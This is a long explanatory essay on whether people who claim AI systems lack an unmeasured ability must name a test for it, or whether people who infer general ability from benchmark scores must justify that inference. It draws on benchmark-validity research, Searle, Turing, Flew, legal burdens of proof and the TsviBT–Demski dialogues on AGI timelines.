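# Who must prove that AI systems lack an ability no benchmark can measure

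## What is being claimed, and what a burden of proof is

Researchers and developers compare AI systems mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. People who use the systems every day often report that something important is missing, such as originality, judgement or the ability to learn on the job. An unmeasured gap is an ability that someone says an AI system lacks and that no existing benchmark measures. The dispute is over whether the person who asserts such a gap, the claimant, must demonstrate it, or whether those who read high scores as a sign of general ability must first justify that reading.

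A hypothetical case illustrates most of the dispute. A researcher who runs a university laboratory gives a language model every test that she gives her doctoral students. She fully accepts that the model does as well as they do, but says it lacks research judgement, meaning a sense of which question deserves a year's work and when to drop an unproductive one. A colleague asks how she knows, and she has no score to show him. He can challenge her to name a test the model would fail, and she can reply that he is treating the model's results as evidence of something the tests never measured.

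### Why benchmarks might miss an ability

There are three quite different reasons why the researcher might have no score to show.

Perhaps nobody has yet built a benchmark for the ability. Research judgement becomes apparent over months, but a benchmark needs tasks that evaluators can run many times and mark without dispute. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. An ability that appears only in long, untidy work can go unmeasured simply because measuring it is slow and expensive.

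A test may also exist but be saturated, so that it no longer distinguishes between test-takers. If the model, its rivals and all the students score 96% on the department's methods exam, the exam cannot show any difference in ability between them, however large.

The missing thing may also be something that no behaviour could reveal on any test. Searle (1980) gave the best-known argument for such a gap in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols purely by their shape. Unknown to him, the batches are background knowledge, a story and questions about the story, and the symbols he hands back are answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese.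 A computer following the same rules does only what he does, so Searle concluded that the computer understands nothing either.

Searle was arguing against what he called strong AI, the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises his argument as follows. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it comes to understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false. Defenders of the "systems reply" answer that the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rulebook and notes, and that the whole system understands. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the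 work in his head and still understand nothing. Others point out that people judge whether someone else understands by behaviour alone, and ask why the room should have to meet a stricter test.

Neither reply changes the quality of the room's answers, which Searle stipulated were perfect. The program that provoked his paper, built by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, could answer only a few questions about what happened in a restaurant. A critic who complained that it was too narrow would have been making a claim about capability, and a few more questions would have settled it. Searle's stipulation removed every failure that a test could catch, so the remaining dispute was about whether anything in the room understood Chinese.

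A claim that an AI system has a gap that makes no difference to its behaviour is a claim about understanding or mind, not capability. A capability is something a system can do. If two systems would do equally good work on every task, under all conditions and over any length of time, then neither has a capability that the other lacks. Any remaining difference between them may matter a great deal to a philosopher of mind, but it will not affect the work they do.

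The researcher's complaint could be of either sort, and her colleague can find out which by asking what would go differently if the model ran her laboratory for five years. If she answers that it would waste the money on poor questions, she is claiming that it lacks a capability, and five years could in principle show whether she is right. If she answers that its choices might be as good as her best student's but it would still have no judgement, she is making Searle's kind of claim, and no measurement will bear on it. She might also hold that the model lacks understanding and will *therefore* go wrong in unfamiliar situations, which is a prediction about behaviour with a philosophical explanation attached. Others can judge the prediction without settling the philosophy. The dispute about unmeasured gaps concerns abilities that would show in behaviour but for which the test is either missing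 or saturated.

### Tests and the abilities behind them

Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric counts an answer as right only if it matches the key exactly.

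Operationalizing a claim means stating it as an observable test whose outcome others can judge. The researcher could collect fifty research proposals written after the model's training ended, ask the model and her students to rank them, and compare the rankings two years later with what the proposals produced. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is meant to measure, in this case research judgement. This test's validity could be low, because a model might rank the proposals well merely by spotting fashionable topics, which attract money and publications whatever their merit.

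*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats every capability of a language model as a construct, a quantity that can't be measured directly the way height can. It takes two checks from Cronbach and Meehl (1955): a test's scores should agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, and agree less with scores on tests of different abilities. These checks are feasible for mathematics, which has many benchmarks to compare, but harder to apply to research judgement, because a first test would have no second one to agree with. Established benchmarks often lack evidence of validity too. Of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

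*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of what can go wrong, in which a studious scholar and the answer key both score 100% on an exam. The example separates competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what a system shows of that ability on a given occasion. The answer key performs perfectly but has no competence, because it is only a piece of paper. A model can also perform worse than its competence would allow, for instance when it works out the right answer but loses the mark for setting it out wrongly. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a specific output format, which can itself be difficult to follow.

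How much of a model's competence shows in its performance depends partly on elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that people use to bring out what it can do. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 came close to 100% on GSM8K with what Saxon and colleagues call "prompting and decoding tricks", meaning special ways of wording the request and choosing the model's output. A score therefore measures a model together with a way of using it. The colleague who doubts the researcher is entitled to ask how hard she tried to elicit good judgement from the model before deciding it had none.

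*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines an index of benchmark saturation. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the standard error of that gap, which gives a ratio R. The index is exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. The paper calculates the standard error with the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks do not look artificially precise.

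Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, which count as 100, and the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%. The standard error of the gap is then about 3.4 percentage points, R is about 0.6, and the index is 0.70, just inside the band that Akhtar and colleagues call high. If the fifth-best model scored 85%, the index would be below 0.01. Akhtar and colleagues computed the index for 60 language benchmarks, and it was at least 0.7 for 29 of them.

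That count needs some care, because the index measures how tightly the scores bunch, not how high they are. On some of the 29 tests, the leading models could be stuck at similar scores well short of full marks. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and they concede that it is often hard to tell from saturation in practice. Even when the scores bunch near the top, the models may have mastered the ability, or the test may have no questions left that are hard enough to separate them. The scores fit both explanations, so the colleague will prefer the first and the researcher the second.

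Developers tend to stop reporting scores on saturated tests. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several leading models have passed 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no score for it or for the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. But a missing score does not prove saturation, since a developer may also leave out a benchmark because of its cost or for marketing reasons.

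### Producing evidence and persuading

A burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for a claim. If the person who has that duty doesn't meet it, others may reject the claim. The standard of proof is how strong the reasons must be before others accept the claim or act on it. Courts must define both clearly, and lawyers have found that the burden includes more than one duty.

In *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, Prakken and Sartor distinguish a burden of production, the duty to offer enough evidence to put an issue in play, from a burden of persuasion, the duty to convince whoever decides the issue or else lose it. In a murder trial, the prosecution must persuade the court that the accused killed and meant to, but it does not have to begin by refuting every defence he might raise. If he wants to plead self-defence, he only has to produce some evidence for it, and the prosecution must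 then persuade the court that he did not act in self-defence.

So an argument can require the other side to produce evidence without shifting the burden of persuasion. In American civil cases, Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party a presumption counts against to produce evidence rebutting it, but the burden of persuasion "remains on the party who had it originally". Prakken and Sartor would describe some of these shifts differently. On their account, the burden of production never shifts, because it lapses once a party has met it. A *tactical* burden moves back and forth instead, which is the risk of losing the point by saying nothing more. The distinction between these two burdens matters much less outside a courtroom, where no judge can dismiss the researcher's claim for lack of evidence. There, having to produce evidence mostly means that a side now seems likely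 to lose the point if it says nothing more.

Suppose the burden of persuasion lies with the researcher. If she only asserts that the model lacks judgement, her colleague need not answer. Suppose she then describes four projects in which the model was free to choose a question and each time chose one that her students recognised as a dead end. He now has to produce evidence in reply, perhaps other projects in which it chose well. But the burden of persuasion is still hers, so if his cases are about as good as hers, she has failed to show that the model lacks judgement.

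If the colleague bears the burden of persuasion instead, because he infers research judgement from exam scores, the same evenly balanced evidence leaves his claim unestablished. Who bears this burden therefore matters only when the evidence leaves people in doubt, which is likely to happen often where the relevant tests are missing or saturated. As Prakken and Sartor put it, a fact-finder who remains unconvinced of a statement need not be convinced that it is false. So if the researcher fails to prove that the model lacks judgement, that failure does not show that the model has it.

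How strong the reasons must be is a separate matter. *Addington v. Texas* (Burger, 1979), a US Supreme Court decision, describes a standard of proof as a way to divide the risk of error between the parties. In an ordinary dispute over money, the plaintiff need only show that his claim is more likely true than not, so the two sides share the risk roughly equally. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so it bears almost all of the risk. The case was about confining a man to a mental hospital against his will, and the Court chose an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence.

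One of its reasons was that psychiatric diagnosis, as Burger wrote, rests largely on "impressions" filtered through the diagnostician's experience, and such a diagnosis might never be able to meet the criminal standard. The researcher's verdict on the model is much more like a diagnosis than like an eyewitness report of a crime, so under a standard that no expert impression could meet, she would lose whatever she said. The comparison helps her only partly, because the psychiatrists in *Addington* were interpreting threats and assaults that nobody disputed. A supervisor who reports an impression without the episodes behind it offers much weaker evidence.

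The researcher and her colleague therefore face three questions. The first is whether anyone can argue for a gap that no existing test shows, or whether the claim is empty until someone defines a way to measure it. If it can be argued for, the second question is whether she must persuade him, because she says that something is missing, or he must persuade her, because he infers from scores that it is present. The third is what should count as evidence. The candidates are the scores, the model's failures, how earlier claims like hers turned out, and the opinions of people who work with the systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has collected such opinions by surveying its own staff.

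## The view that whoever asserts a gap must name a test for it

When the colleague challenges the researcher to name a test that the model would fail, he places the burden of proof on whoever asserts an unmeasured gap. He thinks that person must describe an observation that would show the claim is wrong, and that others may ignore the claim until then. The test does not have to exist yet, as long as the claimant has defined the claim in terms of something that could be measured.

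### Turing's objectors

The mathematician Alan Turing answered claims of this kind when very few people had used a digital computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed an "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He also replied to objections, including a group he called "arguments from various disabilities". These objectors granted that machines could do everything he had described, but insisted that nobody would ever make one do X. His examples of X included having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. People still say that language models cannot do the last two.

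Turing remarked that the objectors usually offered no support. He thought they had reached their conclusion by "scientific induction", generalizing from the machines they had seen. A person in 1950 had seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and naturally concluded that all machines had to be like that. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the limitations to the very small storage capacity of most machines. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been rare.

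This diagnosis only partly fits the researcher. Turing's objectors were talking about every machine that anyone would ever build, whereas she is talking about one model that she has watched work, so her observations are ordinary evidence about it. She would repeat the objectors' mistake if she concluded that no later model could have research judgement. She might also repeat it if she had used the model in only one way, because the limit she noticed could lie in her prompts.

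Turing's treatment of originality shows what asking for a test involves. He had little answer to the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, and replied with the proverb that there is nothing new under the sun. He preferred a variant, that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could answer directly that machines often surprised him. He expected his critic to credit the surprise to a creative act in Turing's own mind. Turing thought that this reply led back to an argument about consciousness, which he considered closed.

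A better reply for the critic would have been that surprise, though easy to test for, is a poor sign of originality. Turing said he was surprised largely because he had hurried his calculations about what the machine would do, and a badly wired doorbell can surprise its owner in the same way. Turing had made the claim testable by replacing it with a different one. Anyone who demands a test risks doing the same, and the claimant can fairly object to a test that measures something else.

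Turing also did not think that a machine has an ability just because nobody has proved otherwise. Ada Lovelace had written in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence that such machines could think for themselves, which is different from knowing that they could not. The researcher can always limit herself to a similar claim. If she says only that she has seen no sign of judgement in the model, she is describing her evidence and need not name a test.

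### Flew's gardener

In the same year, the philosopher Antony Flew told a story in *Theology & Falsification* about two explorers who find a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds. One says a gardener must tend it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch and see nobody. The believer suggests the gardener is invisible, so they put up an electrified fence and patrol it with bloodhounds. Nothing touches the wire and the dogs never bark. The believer now says the gardener is also intangible, has no scent and makes no sound. The sceptic finally asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

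Flew was writing about religious belief, but his reasoning applies to any assertion. To assert something is to deny its negation, so one way to find out what a person means is to ask what they would accept as evidence against their claim. If they would accept nothing, they have denied nothing and so have asserted nothing. Flew called this "the death by a thousand qualifications" because the believer never openly gives up the claim and may not notice that it has lost its content.

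Claims about AI systems can lose their meaning in the same way. Suppose a user says a model cannot do original mathematics. The model proves a new theorem, and he says the method was standard. It then introduces a definition that mathematicians adopt, and he says the definition only recombines old ideas. Each answer may be fair, but after enough of them he should be able to say what an original model would do differently.

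Flew objected only to some qualifications. A claimant may narrow a claim as long as what remains could still turn out false. H. G. Wells's invisible man, for example, could not be seen, but he was otherwise an ordinary man, and dogs could smell him.

Defenders of this view tend to overlook that the parable also fits the colleague. He believes an unseen ability lies behind the model's exam scores. If the model picks a hopeless research question, he can say the prompt was bad. If it does so again with a better prompt, he can say it needed more time or better tools. He is then like the believer in the gardener, and the researcher can ask him what would persuade him that the ability is missing. Flew's question gives no reason to demand a test only from the person who asserts a gap.

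The philosopher R. M. Hare replied to Flew that religious utterances are not statements but expressions of a *blik*, his word for a general approach or attitude. Some complaints about AI systems may be the same. A user who says that a model "doesn't really get it", and who would say so whatever it did, may be expressing an unwillingness to rely on it. No one can refute such an attitude, but it doesn't give other people a reason to expect the model to fail.

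### A request for a test in 2023

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, published in July 2023, TsviBT estimated a 3–10% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within about 10 to 15 years. By AGI he meant something that affects the world as humanity does, by figuring out how to figure things out. His estimate was low partly because he thought language models lacked the understanding people use to form and rework concepts.

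A commenter, Adele Lopez, asked TsviBT whether there was a specific thing that language models would not do soon, but that would make him expect AGI much earlier if one did it within three years. He answered that they would not understand things deeply, for instance by finding new analogies for an idea or reshaping it under new constraints. He added that someone would now show him a model making an analogy, and that he would not care without more context.

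Lopez then suggested some concrete feats, including solving a mathematical problem by introducing a new definition that people found useful. TsviBT pointed out that a short program could print many definitions by pairing mathematical properties from a list, and some of them would probably be new and useful. He said he would be impressed if a language model had been the first to find one of the standard notions of curvature.

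TsviBT also proposed training a model on text with everything related to angular momentum removed, then giving it examples and time to think, and seeing whether it could answer questions about angular momentum. Nick Tarleton later wrote that he would be surprised if a near-future model could not do roughly this. TsviBT replied that he would not be very surprised if one could, and called his own example "very underspecified/confused". Because important concepts are spread out over intellectual history, he could not say whether the deletion should also cover related ideas such as the cross product. Flew's sceptic would still have recognized the pattern, since TsviBT kept the claim that models lack understanding after questioning the test he had proposed.

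Around the turn of 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt told TsviBT that the best way to persuade people who expected AGI soon was to "better operationalize" what AI systems would not soon be able to do, so that somebody could judge the outcome. TsviBT offered three criteria: a system would independently come up with many mathematical concepts about as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on its own, or perform as well as the language models of the time after training on 1/300 as much data.

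TsviBT then explained how a system could meet the last criterion without showing what he had in mind. Someone could train a small model on a large model's activations (the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text), and the small model might match current systems on many benchmarks with far less "data". TsviBT would say that this missed the point, because one could equally copy the large model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) into the small one and claim to have used no data at all. He expected people to answer that the system had met his criterion and to accuse him of moving the goalposts, which was why he found the question frustrating.

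TsviBT's objection to the small model is reasonable, because the criterion was about learning a lot from little data, and the small model would have benefited indirectly from the large model's data. The exclusion also differs from the believer's excuses about the gardener in ways that others can verify. TsviBT announced it before anyone had claimed to meet the criterion, and anyone with access to the training records could check whether it applied. Many possible results would still count against him, such as a model that learned equally well from a small amount of ordinary text.

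TsviBT also rejected the demand for a test. He wrote that people constantly make judgements they could not state precisely enough to bet on, such as whether a defendant acted with intent or whether a project is worth doing, and that they are right to rely on them. He thought he should be able to say "but you can tell that these AIs don't understand stuff" and start a conversation from there, without first having to find a task that other people would be forced to recognize as a fair test and that would not turn out to be well represented in the training data or easy to do without creativity.

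But the same thread shows that persistence can produce a better test. A reader of *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* proposed that a system solve more than 95% of the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, without having seen any human proof, problem or mathematical library. The problems would be stated only in the language of set theory. TsviBT asked whether the system could see computer-generated proofs, or papers with only the proofs removed. If the reader meant essentially no access to human mathematics, he wrote, success would be "really crazy to see", but he would be much less sure what solving 25% of the problems meant. He called this test harder than his own criteria but "much more operationalized", and wanted to use it as his standard example. That a reader came up with it suggests that the person claiming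 a gap and the person doubting it may do better to look for a test together than to argue over who should supply one.

### The argument in steps

The case for requiring a test combines Flew's point about meaning with Turing's complaint about missing support:

1. If a system lacks a capability, then in some circumstances it will do worse than a system that has it.
2. A person who says that the capability is missing can describe some of those circumstances, and can say what result would make them withdraw the claim.
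3. Once they have done so, other people can check the claim, or at least work out what checking it would take.
4. If they cannot do so, or if they disown every test as soon as a system passes it, nobody else can tell whether the claim is true or false.
5. Nobody should believe or act on a claim when they have no way to tell whether it is true or false.
6. So whoever asserts an unmeasured gap must name a test for it, and until then others may set the claim aside.

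Step 1 follows from what a capability is. The conclusion is fairly modest, since people can set a claim aside without believing the opposite, as Hartree did with Lovelace's machines. Step 5 may set too high a standard of proof where ignoring a true warning would be very harmful.

Step 2 is the most doubtful. TsviBT in effect denies it when he says "you can tell", because a person may recognize an ability, or its absence, without being able to describe in advance what would settle the matter. Step 2 may also give a passed test too much weight, since a result can count against a claim without forcing anyone to withdraw it. In a later comment, TsviBT imagined a system that performed about as well as GPT-4 after training on less than ten times what a well-read adult has read. This would surprise him and make him somewhat more worried, but he would not conclude that AGI was about to arrive.

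### Telling hot from cold before thermometers

The strictest version of the demand comes from physics. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the American physicist Percy Bridgman held that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which people apply it, a position called operationalism. Length, for example, is what one gets by laying rulers end to end. Astronomers who measure a distance with light perform different operations, so strictly speaking they have a different concept, even if both are called "length". Bridgman had been impressed by Einstein, who showed that physicists had talked about distant events happening at the same time without asking how anyone would establish that they did. If operationalism were right, a claim about research judgement would have no content until somebody specified how to measure it.

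One reason strict operationalism fails is that if every procedure defines its own concept, nobody can say that a new instrument measures the old quantity better, or that a test measures the wrong thing. If "research judgement" simply meant a score for ranking fifty proposals, it would make no sense to complain that a model had earned the score by spotting fashionable topics. Every test would automatically have construct validity. The colleague can't want that either, because he would have no reason to prefer a good test to a bad one.

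The history of temperature raises a different difficulty, because people could tell hot from cold by touch long before anyone could measure temperature. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang traced this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). The early instruments, called thermoscopes, showed whether one thing was hotter than another but gave no numbers, and people had reason to trust them because they broadly agreed with touch. Numerical thermometers needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, and investigators had to decide whether water always boils at the same temperature without already having a reliable thermometer. Eventually people used the instruments to correct judgments made by touch. For example, if one hand has been in hot water and the other in cold, the same lukewarm water feels cool to the first and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives a single reading.

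People discussed heat before they could measure it. Otherwise, nobody would have had a reason to build a thermometer or a way to tell whether it worked. A researcher who says AI systems lack judgement can argue that the study of judgement is at the same early stage. She can already tell good judgement from bad, and any measurement of it would have to start from what people like her can tell.

The colleague has a good answer. People could check each other's judgements of hot and cold, even though "you can tell" makes those judgements sound private. Two people could each put a hand in two basins and compare their answers. They could also check the answers against other events, such as which basin melted a lump of wax sooner. So people could test the claim that one basin was hotter, and thereby meet the demand in step 3, long before they had a scale, a definition or a theory of heat.

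The researcher could meet the demand for a test in much the same way. She could collect the records of twenty projects, some directed by the model and some by students, remove the signs of who directed them, and ask five experienced supervisors to rate the judgement in each. Turing mentioned a similar practice, the oral examination, which examiners use to discover whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". They do this by asking follow-up questions and don't need an answer key. The supervisors would have to agree with one another fairly well. Agreement would not be quite enough, because they could share a prejudice about how good judgement looks on paper, just as a metal railing feels colder to everybody than a wooden one at the same temperature. She would therefore also want to compare their ratings with what the projects went on to produce.

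This answer preserves the demand for a test by making it much easier to meet. The claimant no longer has to provide a benchmark or define the missing ability. She only has to offer a judgement that other people can make independently and compare with hers. Dismissing her merely because no score exists would be unreasonable. But if she refuses even this comparison, or if the supervisors turn out to disagree at random, she can no longer rely on the analogy with heat.

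### Whether behaviour already puts the burden on deniers

Some philosophers go further and say that AI systems' behavior already gives people reason to credit them with general ability. On this view, anyone who denies that ability must name a test and also argue against the existing evidence.

*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) is the most thorough defence of this position. Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. They argue that people are excellent at detecting mental states, with a success rate well over 99%, and point out that hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thing with a mind. Very many people have talked with language models and judged that the models understand and answer questions. Cappelen and Dever count these judgments as a vast amount of strong evidence, and say that "in the absence of countervailing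 evidence" people should believe what it supports. They then argue that whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, that whatever knows things has beliefs, and that whatever answers questions is acting and so has intentions and goals.

A sceptic may describe an imaginary system that behaves like a person but has no mind, as Searle did with his room. On this view, the sceptic must also identify a feature that the system lacks, show that mental states require it, and show that language models lack it too. The imaginary case alone is not enough, because the mere possibility that evidence is misleading does not weaken it. Cappelen and Dever call the resulting exchanges the "Game of Lacks", and they often reply by reversing the sceptic's argument. If the sceptic says that answering questions requires understanding, and that the model has none, they say that the model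 plainly does answer questions and therefore understands.

Cappelen and Dever defend this move with a murder case. Someone objects that Smith cannot have shot Jones because Smith owns no gun. If Smith has signed a confession, and the only reason to think he has no gun is that most people in the area don't have one, we should conclude that he has a gun. If the police have searched his house and the local gun shop's records and found nothing, and the only evidence against him is that he owed Jones money, he may be innocent. The right conclusion depends on which side has the stronger evidence. Cappelen and Dever think that many sceptics about AI have offered nothing stronger than a general feeling that a language model couldn't understand.

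Even if all of this is right, it helps the colleague much less than he might hope. Cappelen and Dever are arguing about whether language models have minds, and they say that a model could reason very poorly in some areas where people reason well. They warn against treating poor performance as a sign that there is no mind, and give the example of children, who make things up and wander off in the middle of a conversation. The researcher could therefore accept that the model has beliefs, goals and plans, and still say that its plans for her laboratory are bad. *Deflating Deflationism (2025)* observes that most commentators argue about some particular mental capacity, and treats Cappelen and Dever as an exception. Claims about unmeasured gaps are also about particular capacities, so a general argument that machines have minds mostly doesn't address them.

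This position is also in some tension with the demand for a test. Cappelen and Dever insist that people need no theory to recognize understanding. Biologists found frogs before they knew what made something a frog, and one can learn whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her. But those speakers could also tell if she didn't speak it. Anyone who trusts people to recognize an ability unaided needs a reason to distrust an experienced user who reports that one is missing. Cappelen and Dever could reply that people are far better at detecting minds than at detecting research judgement. That may well be true, but somebody would have to check how reliable people are in both cases.

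A comment in *Nature* is closer to the dispute about gaps because it concerns general intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered, "The evidence is clear". According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they concluded that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. They also restated Flew's complaint as a point about science, dismissing hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" and always predict failure just beyond what systems have achieved (quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence? (2026)*).

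It is fair to criticize one person for repeatedly retreating to a new claim, but less fair to criticize a group of people this way. If one critic said in 2020 that models would never write working programs, and another says now that they have poor research judgement, the second critic has not retreated. The first critic's mistake is still some evidence about how well people judge such matters, and its weight depends on how similar the two claims are.

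The stronger position also shifts the burden to the researcher only if models' observed behaviour is good evidence for abilities that nobody has tested, and she has not accepted that it is. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims like Chen's confuse high benchmark performance with flexibility in the real world. Some scientists recommend the opposite default, which Rushing (2024) describes in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*. Under their rule, behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive capability unless the system also has some theoretical feature that justifies the inference. The colleague would therefore have to identify such a feature in the model before the exam scores he cites counted as evidence.

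## The view that whoever infers general ability from scores must justify the inference

TsviBT would ask the colleague why good exam results are a reason to think a model has any judgement before anyone asks the researcher to prove that it has none. He sketched this position in his 2023 post and defended it at length in July 2025, writing as Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski.

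Demski and TsviBT were discussing how soon AI would be able to do almost anything better than people can. Demski had put the chance of this by about 2030 at 50–60%, and TsviBT wanted to know what Demski saw in current systems that could support such a high number. TsviBT would also have disagreed with an estimate of 15%, but he would have found it less strange. He expected more justification for a more confident claim.

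### Steel and bridges

TsviBT argues that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, which are discoveries about learning and thinking on the scale of search or gradient descent (the method developers use to train neural networks). Somebody has to build these ideas into a system, because a computer does not contain them by default. So without further evidence, we should expect general intelligence to be a long way off. TsviBT thinks nobody has strong evidence that current systems contain all or most of the ideas, and concludes that we should be very unsure when general intelligence will arrive and spread our probability over many decades instead of concentrating it on the next five years.

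He uses the bridge to answer an intuition he often meets, that general intelligence could arrive at any time because the old obstacles have gone and nobody can name a new one. A bridge doesn't hold weight just because nobody can see a reason for it to fall. Someone has to work out how it will carry the load. Likewise, the colleague may be unable to think of anything that would prevent the model from having research judgement, but that is a poor reason to believe it has any.

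The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that some things succeed unless something stops them, as when animal breeders get good results without understanding why their methods work. TsviBT replied that breeders start with animals that evolution has already made to work, whereas AI developers have nothing comparable to select from.

Developers have an enormous stock of human writing, but TsviBT doubts that it contains the necessary ideas. Mathematicians publish proofs but rarely record the false starts and small mental habits that led to them, and TsviBT thinks they could not write most of these down if they tried. A model trained on the proofs has only the results to learn from. Demski agreed that a text reveals little about how its writer's mind works. He still expected "more of the same" kind of AI research to recover enough of what was missing, and said the whole disagreement might depend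 on this point.

Demski accepted that general intelligence needs new ideas, though he expected them to be easier to find than TsviBT did. He also accepted that steel doesn't turn into bridges by itself, but said a bridge becomes much more likely when people are trying to build one. He doubted that anything followed about how long general intelligence would take, since the same reasoning would seem to show that bridges are a long way off. TsviBT agreed that the builders' efforts make a bridge more likely, but answered that saying they will finish within a few years requires knowing what the first bridge needs, and ideally having seen a working demonstration of its main parts.

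That is a fair answer, but it also shows that the analogy settles little beyond what people should expect before they look at any AI system. Once they have looked, the question is whether language models are the working demonstration. Demski thought they might be, because he could talk to his computer as he would to a person.

### What a good answer shows about whoever gives it

When a person says certain things about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, listeners can infer that the person has a feel for the objects behind the words. Such a person can usually recognise the same structure in an unfamiliar setting, or change one of its properties and sense what would still be true. TsviBT calls applying this inference to language models a "broken inference". A model can produce the same sentences without having these abilities, because its training rewarded the sentences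 themselves.

The researcher's exam relies on the same kind of inference. A student who can answer forty questions on experimental design has nearly always spent years in laboratories and learned much there that the exam doesn't cover. She can therefore learn a lot about the student from a short exam, but this works because of how students learn. To draw the same conclusion about a model, the colleague has to give a reason to think that abilities that go together in students also go together in models. Cappelen and Dever's appeal to people's excellent record at detecting minds has a similar problem, since people built up that record before language models existed.

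A weaker inference from scores can still be useful. TsviBT himself wrote that the existence of language models should make people expect AGI somewhat sooner. He thinks they overestimate how much sooner because of what he calls the "missing update". Suppose everyone in a department believed that only someone with good scientific sense could pass its methods exam, and then a model passed it. They could conclude that the model has more scientific sense than they expected, or that the exam requires less of it than they thought. Both are probably true to some extent. TsviBT complains that people draw the first conclusion and forget the second.

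Demski accepted something like this. He had expected machines that could converse fluently to have much more "actual understanding" than language models turned out to have. But he allowed that this expectation might still be right, and that people might have been wrong only to suppose that everything would arrive at once. On that view, current models are like the first aeroplanes, and the missing understanding will follow as the technology matures.

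If a researcher concludes after every success by a model that the task must have been easy, no success can count against her view, just as no evidence could count against the invisible gardener in Antony Flew's parable. She can avoid this by saying in advance which tasks she thinks require judgement and accepting that a model that does them probably has some.

### Getting an idea for oneself

TsviBT thinks current models mostly lack an ability he calls "originariness". A person has an idea "originarily" when they are the source of their own grasp of it, rather than copying it from someone else. A pupil who works out a theorem alone has it originarily even if Euclid proved it first. TsviBT's main example is a child who largely works out for herself what a chair is, and then learns that the word "chair" names the concept she already has. He thinks language models mostly copy concepts that people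 have already formed.

Demski replied that models are already a little original. He cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, in which a language model saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function and could sometimes write out the function's code. The model had therefore inferred something that its training data did not state. TsviBT thought the model had only attached a new name to elements it already possessed, like a child learning the word "chair" after she has the concept. He considered forming the concept the important part, and he didn't think the experiment showed it.

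This sounded to Demski like a "god of the gaps" argument, because people can always define creativity to include only what machines have not yet done. He preferred to divide creativity into abilities that come in degrees, such as combining known concepts in useful new ways, or forming new concepts while working on an unfamiliar problem. He thought models could clearly do the first to a limited extent, but he was less sure about the second. TsviBT credited models with a "tiny but nonzero" amount of fairly fluid intelligence, meaning the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems. So they disagreed mainly about how much of this ability models had and how quickly it would grow.

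Benchmark scores can't settle that disagreement, because a copied idea and an independently formed one can produce the same answer. To tell them apart, someone has to know what the system saw in training. But originariness is still a capability, because a system that only takes over existing concepts will get stuck on problems that need a concept nobody has formed yet, and many research problems are of that kind.

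### Why gaps should be most common where measurement is hard

Early in the dialogue, Demski argued from a trend. GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, and by 2024 Claude 3 Opus wrote like a graduate student in every subject at once. He thought it would be an odd coincidence for progress to stop at about the human level. TsviBT pointed out that it would be no coincidence, because models learn mostly from what humans have written. Demski conceded that this defeated his argument in its original form.

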